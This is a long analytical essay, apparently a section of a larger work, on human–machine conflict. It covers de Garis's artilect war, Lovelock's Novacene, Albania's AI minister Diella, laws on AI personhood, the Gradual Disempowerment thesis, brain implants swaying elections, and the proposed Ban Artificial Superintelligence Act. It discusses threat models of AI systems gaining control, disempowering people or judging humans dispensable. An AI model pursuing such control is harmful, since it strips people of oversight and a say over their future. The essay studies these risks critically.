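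So a great deal depends on whether the Terrans know how well armed the Cosmists are. The Cosmists could try to deter an attack by revealing their weapons, but that would help the Terrans prepare against them. Fearon describes Japan in the same position before its war with Russia in 1904. The Russians underestimated the Japanese army, and Japan couldn't correct them without revealing how it planned to win. AI would be even easier to misjudge because, as the LessWrong post points out, satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what is running inside it.

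### How many people are Terrans?

De Garis used to end his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe it out. The vote usually fell between 60–40 and 40–60, and he thinks such an even split will make the dispute more bitter. But he also says that most people, himself included, are deeply torn about the question. Many could easily have voted the other way, so they are unlikely to kill for their side.

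In surveys, a clear majority of the US public favours caution. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, asks people in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey whether they support global bans on developing several kinds of being, including merged humans.

| Proposed global ban | Support in 2021 | Support in the 2023 supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience in robots and AI | 58% | 70% |
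| AI-enhanced humans | 63% | 71% |
| Robot-human hybrids | 65% | 72% |

These figures give some support to de Garis's view of how Terrans would treat Cyborgs. Respondents were at least as willing to ban enhanced humans and hybrids as to ban sentient machines, so they showed hybrids no extra sympathy for being partly human. In the 2023 supplement, 59% also opposed uploading human minds to computers.

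The apparent rise between the two years is less certain. The 2021 survey focused on the moral treatment of sentient AI, while the 2023 supplement, which Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) describe in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, focused on risk, which may have made people more cautious. When the institute repeated the original survey in spring 2023, only 62% supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 70% in the supplement soon afterwards. The change of focus may therefore account for about eight of the twelve points by which support seemed to rise. In their report on the spring survey, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (2023), Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis found only nine statistically significant changes among 93 comparisons with 2021, and greater support for bans was not one of them.

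In late 2024, 66% of a nationally representative sample still supported banning sentient AI, as Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes Compared to a Nationally Representative Sample*. Support was only 57% among people who answered the same questions through Prolific, a website for research volunteers. The volunteers knew AI much better; 64% had had a conversation with one, compared with 29% of the representative sample. People who choose to attend a lecture on artificial brains are probably more like the volunteers, which may partly explain why de Garis's votes came out so even. Pauketat (2026) reports in *2025 End of Year Summary* that the institute ran another wave of the survey in 2025, but gives no results from it.

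The questions were also worded differently. De Garis's audiences had just heard a talk about godlike machines and had to answer yes or no. The AIMS figure for support includes people who only "somewhat agree" with a ban and excludes those with no opinion. The survey also doesn't define "AI-enhanced human", so one respondent may have pictured a killer cyborg from a film and another a patient with an implant. Neither de Garis nor the institute asked whether anyone would fight.

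If about two thirds of Americans are Terrans, they can elect a government that bans artilects instead of staging a coup. The ban wouldn't bind China, and it would need policing for as long as anyone wanted to build or become an artilect. Powell notes that states sometimes go to war because guarding against a threat forever would cost more than trying to destroy it. If the ban required inspectors in every data centre and neurosurgical operating theatre, a Terran government might eventually be tempted to go to war for the same reason.

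## James Lovelock's electronic beings and their need for a living planet

De Garis's Terrans want to strike first because they can't be sure that superior machines would let people live. James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, thought the machines would have a selfish reason to spare people. In *Novacene* (2019), written with the journalist Bryan Appleyard, he argues that machines will need a cool Earth and will preserve living things because living things keep it cool. "Novacene" is his name for the age in which electronic beings replace humans as the most intelligent creatures on the planet.

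James Lovelock used the word "cyborg" for a wholly electronic being. He thought the age of these cyborgs began with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that in 2017 taught itself chess and Go within a day by playing against itself. Because AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for the best conventional program, Lovelock credited it with a form of intuition. But its engineers chose the games and supplied the rules, so it is a long way from an independent form of life.

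### Ten thousand times faster

Lovelock expected cyborgs to think about 10,000 times faster than people. In BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, a 2019 interview, he bases this on signals travelling 10,000 times slower along neurons than along copper wire. Signals actually travel about two million times faster in wires, at about 200 million metres per second compared with about 100 in fast nerves. The book extract in Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100* (2019) is closer, giving an advantage of a million in theory and 10,000 in practice.

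Lovelock seems to have mixed up the two figures, 10,000 and a million, when he writes that a flight to Australia would feel like 3,000 years to a cyborg. A 24-hour flight would feel like 27 years at 10,000 times human speed, and about 3,000 years at a million times. Thinking speed also depends on how many steps a thought takes, as well as on signal speed. Today's language models write perhaps 50 times as fast as most people type, though thousands of them can work at once.

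Lovelock says people act about 10,000 times faster than plants, so cyborgs would see people roughly as people see plants. Cyborg scientists might even exhibit live humans, much as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants. Lovelock loved gardens and meant this to be reassuring. He also found it almost impossible to imagine people and cyborgs negotiating, which seems too pessimistic. People, unlike plants, can write letters, and a cyborg could read one however long it took to arrive.

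### How living things cool the planet

According to the Gaia hypothesis, which Lovelock developed with the biologist Lynn Margulis, living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the Earth fit for life. Meehan Crist quotes his main evidence in *our cyborg progeny*, a review of *Novacene* in the London Review of Books. The Sun's output has risen by 20% in 3.5 billion years, enough to have heated the surface to 50°C and sterilised the planet, yet the Earth has stayed habitable.

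Life helps cool the Earth by removing carbon dioxide, which traps heat. Microscopic sea organisms called coccolithophores build shells from calcium carbonate, and when they die the shells pile up on the seabed as chalk. On land, plants speed up weathering, the slow reaction in which rainwater and carbon dioxide break down rock.

In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson built a computer model called Daisyworld to show that such a system needs no foresight. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their planet, while white ones reflect it. As the star grows brighter, white daisies do better and spread, which cools the planet. If the planet gets too cold, the black ones spread again.

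The biologist Stephen Jay Gould called Gaia a metaphor, not a mechanism. Watson himself later suggested that complex life could only have evolved on a planet whose climate had stayed stable, so any observer would find a long run of stability in their planet's past, and Earth's may have been luck. Lovelock's case for peace doesn't depend on this dispute. It only requires that life cools the Earth now, which is widely accepted, and that the effect is large. But weathering also happens without life and speeds up in warmer conditions, so a lifeless Earth might be much hotter than today's and still keep its oceans, whereas Lovelock thought it would end up like Venus.

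### Why he expected peace

Lovelock argues that as the Sun gets brighter, cyborgs will have to keep the Earth cool, because too much heat would kill them along with everything else. He expects them to see that organic life already cools the planet and to want to preserve it. Since people are part of organic life, he thinks the cyborgs will keep them as collaborators. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene*, a summary for Earth Day, quotes his hope that the Novacene may be "one of the most peaceful ages of the Earth".

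Lovelock didn't expect the machines to be kind or obedient, so his argument depends on their need for a living planet. In the extract Nautilus published, he says that without Gaia, cyborgs "would in no time be our masters". Even with Gaia, people would no longer be the most intelligent beings and would have no more authority over cyborgs than a pet has over its owner.

### What heat would do to a machine

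Lovelock sets the limit for life on Earth at about 50°C in one passage and at a global average of 47°C in another. *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, by the science journalist Corey Powell (2019), describes the limit as a temperature that neither people nor cyborgs can tolerate. Electronics can tolerate much more. Manufacturers commonly rate industrial chips for surroundings of up to 85°C, and many chips for cars up to 125°C. In 2017 NASA engineers reported that simple silicon carbide circuits had run for 521 hours at about 460°C in a chamber simulating the surface of Venus. Lovelock thought electronic life might in theory withstand 200°C.

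Lovelock's real reason for the lower limit is the ocean. In a chapter republished as *Gaia's Fever*, he explains that once the sea surface passes about 40°C, evaporating water traps enough heat to evaporate more water, and the warming runs away. The ocean could eventually become supercritical steam, a state between liquid and gas that dissolves rock. A chip that works in a dry oven at 200°C would not last long in that steam. Because the limit comes from the planet, it applies only while the machines live on one with oceans.

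Plants could probably keep helping until the machines reached this limit. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) describes a paper that puts land plants' upper limit at 65°C, based on a grass that grows in volcanically heated ground with the help of a fungus. If that is right, plants may keep drawing down carbon dioxide until runaway warming begins.

But the danger is remote. The Earth's average temperature is about 15°C, and Lovelock considered 47°C very unlikely in the imaginable future. He expected the Sun to take several hundred million years to make the planet uninhabitable. Three hundred million years would feel like three trillion to a being that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person. When Corey Powell asked about this in *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, Lovelock conceded that cyborgs "may not worry" about something so distant.

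He gives a better answer in the book, where he compares the Earth to himself at 99. An old planet may not recover from an accident that a young one would survive. If an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption killed much of the life that removes carbon dioxide, an Earth that was already warm could overheat quickly. Careful machines might therefore want to keep the planet cool as insurance. They would also need less electricity to cool themselves. The Ecologist's *Gaia, cyborgs and the memory industry*, a 2025 critique by Herbert Girardet, says that cooling can take 40% of a data centre's energy. However, saving electricity is a much weaker motive than survival, and machines could also do it by moving to Antarctica.

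### Mirrors, sulphur and space

The machines' need for a cool planet protects people only if organic life is the best way to cool it, and Lovelock suggested several other ways. He thought cyborgs could easily cover large areas of the Earth with mirrors. Mossman (2019), who interviewed him for the New Statesman, reports that he proposed having aircraft release about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide as a sunshade, and that he thought machines might carry out such schemes. Mount Pinatubo's eruption released nearly that much in 1991 and cooled the Earth by about half a degree, but the effect faded within a few years, so the aircraft would have to keep releasing the gas.

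A shade in space would last longer. The Sun brightens by about 1% every 110 million years. Blocking 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would take a shade of about 1.3 million square kilometres, roughly the size of Peru. If organic life disappeared, the machines would also have to offset the warming from the extra carbon dioxide. In climate models, blocking a little under 2% of sunlight offsets a doubling of carbon dioxide. A sixteenfold rise is four doublings, so offsetting it would require blocking about 7%, with a shade slightly larger than Brazil. Nobody could build that today, but it seems well within reach of beings millions of times more intelligent than people, with millions of years to do it.

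Forests and algae already exist and repair themselves, but they take up space. Plants typically store about 1% of the energy in sunlight, whereas a solar panel converts about 20% into electricity, so machines might prefer panels. In Powell's account, Lovelock imagined that cyborgs might replace green plants with silicon ones and grow trees that bear batteries instead of fruit. Oxygen would then run low and the sky would turn brown. Lovelock wrote that "organic Gaia will probably die" eventually, and that the cyborgs would not grieve for humans.

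So Lovelock was promising peace only for the early Novacene, and it isn't clear how long that would be. Powell reports that the whole age could last about a billion years. Appleyard, in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, says Lovelock gave it about a century. A century would cover most of the lives of people born at its start, but cyborgs would have the equivalent of a million years to think of an alternative to forests.

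Tom Chivers, who reviewed the book for UnHerd, asks why such powerful machines would keep the Earth in a recognisable form. He suggests they could strip away the warm atmosphere or turn the planet into processors. Removing the atmosphere would be far harder than shading the planet with mirrors. Lifting the gas out of the Earth's gravity would take at least as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in about 60 years. The oceans would then start to evaporate and form a new atmosphere, and removing them as well would take about 16,000 years' worth of that energy. Chivers is right that Lovelock hadn't ruled out drastic changes, but mirrors are a more serious problem for Lovelock's argument because they would take far less energy.

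The machines could also leave Earth. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that nowhere else in the Solar System would suit them better, and "Mars certainly wouldn't". But in the book he says that oxygen is a nuisance to cyborgs and that Earth has too much water for their comfort, and he wonders if they might move to Mars.

Lovelock's electronic beings might not need a planet. A computer in space can lose heat only by radiating it away, but the radiator would not have to be impossibly large. A flat panel at 27°C radiates about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides combined, so a data centre using a billion watts would need a radiator of about 1.1 square kilometres. Its solar panels would have to cover more than three times that area. Girardet mentions that developers are already considering data centres in space, and Musk has talked of superintelligence spreading beyond Earth. Leaving Earth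 would end the machines' need for forests, but it could also be good for people, because they would no longer be in the machines' way.

### Forests without people

Even if machines always needed forests and algae, they wouldn't necessarily need people. Crist makes this objection in the London Review of Books, and wonders whether nostalgia or a sense of humour would lead the cyborgs to keep humans. Appleyard, who helped write the book, similarly says that Gaia "doesn't need us".

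BBC Science Focus put the question to Lovelock. He said plants would have to stay because something must capture the Sun's energy. People, he said, contribute "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level", and this would have to continue. But his cyborgs are already highly intelligent, and people, who think 10,000 times more slowly, have little to offer them on how to run a climate.

People are also the main reason the planet is warming now. When Powell pointed out that humans were doing a poor job of keeping the Earth stable, Lovelock agreed and said part of the problem was that "there's just too many of us". Machines that wanted a cool planet might also conclude that there are too many people. They could instead just stop people from burning coal, which would restrict people's freedom but leave them alive. Still, needing a cool Earth gives machines a reason to control people,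 but no clear reason to keep them around.

Lovelock also hoped that cyborgs would enjoy having people around. They might, but enjoying the plants at Kew Gardens has not led humans to protect plants in general. Humans still clear about 10 million hectares of forest a year.

### When a shared need protects the weaker party

Lovelock's argument fails at the point where a substitute becomes cheaper, and the same is true of any argument that a stronger party will look after a weaker one because both need the same thing. Let *K* be what it costs the stronger party each year to keep the weaker one, including the value of any land it could have used for something else. Let *S* be the yearly cost of the cheapest way to meet the need without the weaker party. Self-interest protects the weaker party only while

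*K* < *S*.

Suppose forests deprive the machines of 10 units of solar power a year, and mirrors that cool the planet equally well require 50. The machines keep the forests. If better engineering cuts the mirrors' requirement to 5, the machines no longer have a selfish reason to keep the forests, although they still need a cool planet. The forests would go on cooling the Earth without people, so *S* is zero for people. Even before the mirrors improve, the machines have no selfish reason to give up any power to keep people.

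Horses went through something similar. American farms and cities had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915, because people needed them for transport and power. By 1960 tractors and cars had cut the number to about 3 million, even though people needed transport more than ever. Horse numbers later recovered to several million, mostly because people like riding. Affection can therefore protect the weaker party after it stops being useful, though people still decide how many horses there will be.

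If machines replaced forests with mirrors and the mirrors failed, the planet would have no backup way to stay cool. Getting rid of people could also start a war, in which they might still do serious damage. Cautious machines might therefore keep organic life as a reserve long after they had found a substitute that took fewer resources. This is the most convincing version of Lovelock's case, but it is much stronger for forests than for people, who would do little to cool the planet.

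The formula also assumes that the stronger party acts together. Humans need a stable climate too, and most of them know it, but each country gains from burning fuel while the damage falls on everybody. Competing machines might behave no better. Girardet sees little evidence that AI shares the aim of keeping the Earth habitable, and cites a forecast that data centres will use 8% of US electricity by 2030. That is better evidence about the companies that build them than about independent machines, which don't exist yet, but those companies will shape the goals of the first such machines. Chivers makes a related criticism. He thinks AI will do what people build it to do, and that treating the outcome as inevitable discourages people from trying to build it well.

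Girardet quotes Lovelock's warning that letting adaptive computer systems evolve on military platforms was "potentially the deadliest idea yet introduced" for replacing humans and other organic life. A machine that evolved to win wars would need a cool planet as much as any other machine, but Lovelock evidently didn't trust that need to restrain it.

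## Albania's AI minister and the laws that deny machines personhood

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that his government had appointed an AI system as minister for public procurement, the buying of goods, services and building work with public money. The system is called Diella, after the Albanian word for "sun". Lovelock had expected electronic beings to take charge of the Earth without anybody appointing them.

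### Diella's first year

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website, e-Albania. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) reports that, as minister, it was to assess every bid for a public contract independently and objectively. According to Tirana Times (2025), Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", since Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism.

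A presidential decree made Rama legally responsible for Diella's creation and operation, according to Madhyamam Online's *Albania’s ‘AI-generated minister’ sparks debate over accountability and corruption*, so formal authority stayed with a human. In Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister*, the opposition's Sali Berisha, a former prime minister, still asks who will control Diella. In the same article, the AI researcher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia worries that people will treat a machine's answer as the right one and stop deliberating. The decree doesn't remove that worry, because people could defer to Diella in practice even though Rama is legally responsible.

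Diella seems to have had little authority of either kind so far. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still said that Diella would eventually help evaluate tenders, and that the government had not fully explained how. Rama told the UN General Assembly in September that Diella was an AI "instrument" for making services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

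Prosecutors have accused senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, of steering contracts to a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. As of August, they had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone. Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders. The actress Anila Bisha, who lent Diella her face and voice, is suing to have it suspended as a minister. According to Tirana Times, she told reporters that her contract covered only a digital assistant. The government denies misusing her likeness.

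Whether or not the accusations against AKSHI are true, they show what is wrong with Rama's promise. Criminals can bribe or threaten the people who choose a program's criteria, supply its data and maintain it, even though they can't bribe the program itself. A corrupt engineer might do more damage than a corrupt clerk, because one hidden change to the program could affect every contract. Replacing officials with software also removes people who could refuse an improper order or report it to a prosecutor.

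### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* adds that they feared the delegation of public tasks to something that can't take responsibility for its choices.

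The judges rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints their announcement, which begins with the principle that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. They then explained why they could not review the decrees. The Court can strike down general rules, but these provisions affected only Rama. It can settle disputes between branches of the state, but the members of parliament were not a party to any such dispute. It can also check whether somebody is eligible for a constitutional office, but the judges found that, whatever the decrees called it, Diella did not hold one.

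The judges gave their full reasons on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that they called Diella a program without legal capacity and a tool for processing procurement data. They therefore held that the rules on who may become a minister and what other interests a minister may have do not apply to it.

This is partly reassuring, because nothing Diella produces can bind anybody until a human with the proper powers adopts it. But it also means a program could influence every public contract in the country without passing any of the checks a human minister must pass. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

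### American laws against machine personhood

Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for machines in advance. A legal person can hold rights and duties in its own name, for example by owning property, signing contracts and suing. Companies are legal persons, and without these laws a court could in principle have extended the idea to AI.

Idaho passed a law in 2022 denying personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood in AI, bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects, among other things. The lists extend beyond AI because legislators were also reacting to campaigns for the legal rights of lakes and rivers.

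Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, is more specific. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as a company's director or manager. It would also hold humans responsible for harm that AI causes.

These measures stop an AI system from having a bank account or holding public office in its own name. AI systems that invent things also have no legal recognition as inventors, both in Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 and under US patent law. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be human.

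Companies offer a way around the simpler laws. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how somebody could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that commits it to doing whatever a program decides, and then leave, so that the company has no human members. The program still wouldn't be a legal person, but it would control the company, which is one. Other scholars doubt that courts would let such a company survive. Ohio's ban on AI managers is aimed at such arrangements, although a company with a human manager who always obeyed the program would probably comply.

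### The official who always agrees

No personhood law stops an official from approving whatever a machine recommends. Suppose an official has to sign 200 contracts in a 40-hour week, and judging the bids for one contract properly takes three hours. The official can judge about 13 of them, or 6.7%. If an AI system reaches a recommendation on 95% of the contracts, and the official accepts it whenever there is no time to check, Aghion and Tirole's formula puts the machine's share of the decisions at

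(1 − 0.067) × 0.95 ≈ 0.89.

The machine would decide 89% of the contracts, and the official's signature would be on all of them.

Something similar happened in Michigan, where from 2013 to 2015 the state's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to detect fraudulent benefit claims. The agency later reviewed the cases and found that 85% of about 40,000 accusations made by the program alone were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 others in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different sorts of cases, so the comparison is rough, but human involvement didn't prevent thousands of false accusations.

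European law comes closer to dealing with this. The EU restricts important decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The judges considered who or what had practical authority over the decision, even though the lender formally made it.

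Such a rule is harder to enforce than a ban on personhood, because somebody has to find out how much an official relied on a machine. Officials could be asked to judge a random sample of cases before they see the machine's recommendations. If they usually disagree with the machine in the sample but almost never overrule it elsewhere, they are probably approving its recommendations without judging the cases themselves. But this check takes time, so a government that adopted AI to save time may be unwilling to do it.

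### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Cyborg Periods*, and five colleagues argue that if officials, managers and voters everywhere came to depend on AI, people could permanently lose control of their institutions. This could happen even if no AI system ever sought power. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function. If AI can do what people do, the second reason disappears, and votes and purchases may then have less effect too.

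In the economic part of the argument, employers pay wages because they need workers, and companies compete to make things those workers want to buy. As AI does more of the work, wages make up a smaller share of income, so companies have more reason to serve whoever controls the machines and less reason to serve households. A company that kept its human staff out of loyalty would lose business to cheaper rivals, so the change could continue even if most managers regretted it.

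Culture currently depends on people to invent ideas and pass them on, so ideas that badly harm the people who hold them tend to die out. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. AI systems can write stories, keep people company and argue about politics, and an idea that spread mainly through them would not die out when it harmed humans. Human culture also changes over years or generations, whereas machines could produce and test new ideas in hours, leaving people little time to notice a harmful one.

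Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of US federal revenue, so a government that ruined its workers would lose most of its income. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. If a state drew its revenue from AI companies and used machines for policing and administration, it could survive a general strike, and soldiers could not stop it by refusing orders.

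The three changes would make one another worse. AI companies could use their profits to pay for lobbying and media, people in a culture that admired AI would see less reason to restrain it, and a government that depended on AI for revenue would be reluctant to regulate it. Kulveit and his colleagues think the process could end in human extinction or leave people with no meaningful say over their future.

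Workers, taxpayers and soldiers would then be in the same position as Lovelock's forests, which are safe only until mirrors become cheaper.

### Would people let it happen?

The obvious objection is that AI systems might do what their users want, in which case everyone could have a loyal and very capable adviser to warn them that they were losing control and help them prevent it. Kulveit and his colleagues reply that good advice doesn't solve a problem of competition. A manager's AI might truthfully explain that replacing human staff is bad for society, but also that the company will go bankrupt unless it does so. This reply is right about a single company, but companies and countries have agreed on common rules before, and loyal AI could make such agreements easier to draft and monitor. So it matters a lot whether people negotiate those rules while they still have bargaining power.

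Another objection is that people don't need wages if they own the machines. A government could tax AI profits and share them out, and people might be much richer even with a tiny share of the economy. Alaska has done something like this with oil since 1982, paying almost every resident a yearly dividend from a state investment fund. But in 2016, when oil revenue fell, the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, even though the dividend was very popular and Alaskans could vote. People who depended entirely on such a payment would need a stronger guarantee.

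Oil also provides the best evidence on whether governments neglect citizens they don't need to tax. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries and found that those dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one.

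If Norway is the right comparison, strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, ministries and army. No country has stopped needing nearly all of its people at once, so the experience of oil-rich countries can't show what would happen if one did.

Another criticism is that the paper treats humanity as a single party. Some people will own the AI companies or command the machines, and they may keep their power long after everyone else has lost it. That would be closer to the small-group coup that Davidson and colleagues described than to rule by machines. Kulveit and his colleagues could answer that competition might eventually push even the owners to leave their decisions to AI, but an owner with no serious rivals wouldn't face that pressure. It may make little difference to ordinary citizens whether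 the owners or the machines rule, since neither would need them.

The most convincing part of their argument is that people will have less bargaining power once nobody needs their labour. The argument gives less reason to think they can't write protections into law beforehand. People whose work nobody needs, such as the very old and the severely disabled, often receive expensive care today, but most of them have relatives who vote and pay taxes.

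### Citizens with machine parts

A person with machine parts has a different legal status from a machine. Laws like Idaho's and Utah's deny personhood to artificial intelligence but contain no provisions about people with AI in their bodies. Noland Arbaugh kept his rights to vote, own property and run for office when he received Neuralink's implant. The US Constitution requires a member of the House of Representatives to be at least 25, a citizen for seven years and a resident of the state, but sets no limit on how much of a member's thinking a computer may do.

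Officials have occasionally had to decide whether a device is part of a person's body. In 2004 the British passport authorities objected to a photograph of Neil Harbisson because it showed electronic equipment on his head, but accepted it after he argued that his antenna was part of him. Ownership of such devices is less settled. When the American company Second Sight ran into financial trouble in 2020, more than 350 blind people who relied on its retinal implants for some of their sight could no longer count on repairs or new parts, although the implants had not reduced their legal rights.

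An AI system could therefore gain by merger much of what the law denies it directly. Suppose a senator's brain is linked to a computer that does 99.9% of the thinking, as in Kurzweil's forecast. The law would still recognise one human senator with one vote. The human would hold the formal authority and the computer only practical authority, as it would if the senator took instructions through an earpiece. A senator could reject instructions from an earpiece, but if the linked computer helped to form the senator's wishes, there might be no separate human opinion left to overrule it.

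The rule of one vote per person limits what this could achieve. A machine a million times as powerful as a brain would still get only one vote from each person it joined. But one company might supply implants to many people. Suppose an election has 10 million voters and a margin of 200,000. If 5% of voters had the same company's implant, and its software persuaded a quarter of them to switch from the winner to the loser, 125,000 people would change sides. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin would move by 250,000 and the result would be reversed.

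Courts can already set aside a will or contract if someone exerted undue influence over the person who signed it, and they can appoint a guardian for an adult who cannot make decisions. But these remedies usually depend on a relative or business partner noticing something wrong, and a person whose implant had changed their wishes might seem content. Judges would also have to distinguish a person controlled by an implant from one who had sincerely changed their mind, and mistakes could deprive disabled people with implants of rights they now have.

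A merger would not secure an AI system's position for ever, because the law ties personhood to a living body. In most US states, a person is legally dead once the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working. The senator's seat would then fall vacant and the property would pass to the heirs, even if the machine part kept running and insisted that it was the senator. The same rule would strip an uploaded person of everything unless the law changed. (The sociologist James Hughes would change it, by admitting machines with minds like ours to citizenship.)

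This gives the machine part of a merged person a lasting reason to keep the biological part alive, which Altman's argument lacked. The machine part would need the brain in order to vote and own things, however little thinking the brain still did, but it could ignore what the brain wanted.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop companies from building machines powerful enough to raise most of these problems. On 3 September 2026, they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The bill followed on 23 September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*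 (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers AI systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to reach that level. The second covers AI systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary does not mention brain implants, uploaded minds or any other hybrid of human and machine.

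So the bill's effect on a merger would depend on what counts as the AI system. Neuralink's present implant is far below the threshold. An AI system that matched humans by itself would be illegal even if it were connected to a brain, which would rule out the later stages of Kurzweil's plan. The hard case is a machine part that has modest abilities alone but makes its owner far more capable than any ordinary human. A prosecutor could argue that the person and the part together are a superintelligent system, but judges would probably refuse to treat a citizen as a prohibited product.

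The wording could decide whether an upload running at normal speed is legal. As a copy of a human mind, it would match human performance, so the summary's definition would ban it if a court regarded it as artificial intelligence. Cappelletti describes the threshold as a system that "exceeds" human ability, and under that wording the upload might be legal unless it were sped up.

Most Americans in the AIMS survey would want a ban to cover hybrids, though leaving them out is understandable because none of the dangerous kinds exist yet. The second definition also has a gap for humans and AIs that work together without physically merging. If an AI system could overthrow a government only with the help of a human partner who held office or commanded troops, its developer could argue that the system lacked the prohibited capability. Soundar and alkjash fear this kind of team.

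## Nicholas Agar's case against radical enhancement, and the replies

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, sees a danger in enhanced humans, whom the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does not cover. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that people should reject radical enhancement because it could destroy experiences they value and lead enhanced people to tyrannise everyone else. According to Bronstein's *Book review* (2010), the book challenges four transhumanists in turn: Ray Kurzweil, the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey, Nick Bostrom and James Hughes.

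Agar does not oppose enhancement in general, and in 2004 he published a book defending parents who wanted to enhance their future children. Blackford (2021) explains in *Destiny and Desire* that Agar objects to radical enhancement, which raises an ability far beyond what any human can already reach. Agar thinks moderate enhancement, which raises an ability to a level within or close to the existing human range, is usually a good thing. His benchmarks for that range include Albert Einstein, the sprinter Usain Bolt, and Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. Neuralink's current implant is nowhere near radical by this standard, but the millionfold gain in intelligence that Kurzweil predicts clearly is.

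### Values that depend on the kind of being

Agar's main premise is species-relativism, the view that experiences and ways of living can be valuable for members of one species but not for members of another. Chimpanzees enjoy picking lice out of each other's fur, but few humans envy them, and humans aren't making a mistake by preferring other pastimes. Similarly, a posthuman's pleasures might be wonderful for the posthuman without giving any human a reason to want them.

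Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) reconstructs Agar's argument from this premise. On this reconstruction, people should pursue what honours their own values. Radical enhancement may create beings who are no longer human, and whose lives may therefore lack value from a human point of view, so people shouldn't pursue it.

The claim that such beings would no longer be human relies on a standard biological definition of a species as a population whose members can breed with each other but not with outsiders. Agar thinks radical enhancement might create a barrier to breeding. Blackford answers that the barrier would be mostly psychological. People who didn't age might tend to marry each other, as rich people in Hollywood do, without becoming a separate species. A brain implant also leaves its owner's eggs or sperm unchanged, so even Kurzweil's cloud-connected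 humans could still have children with unenhanced people.

Agar has a better argument that doesn't depend on species. Suppose a woman values her friends above everything else, and an upgrade makes her so clever that they bore her. She may be delighted, but only because the upgrade also changed what she cares about, so her later approval doesn't show that she chose well.

Blackford points out that having a child or training as a doctor also changes people's values, and nobody thinks people should avoid either. But future parents and doctors can watch others who have gone before them, while nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement. He concludes that people should proceed in small steps. His conclusion seems better than Agar's, because only the first people to upgrade would lack examples.

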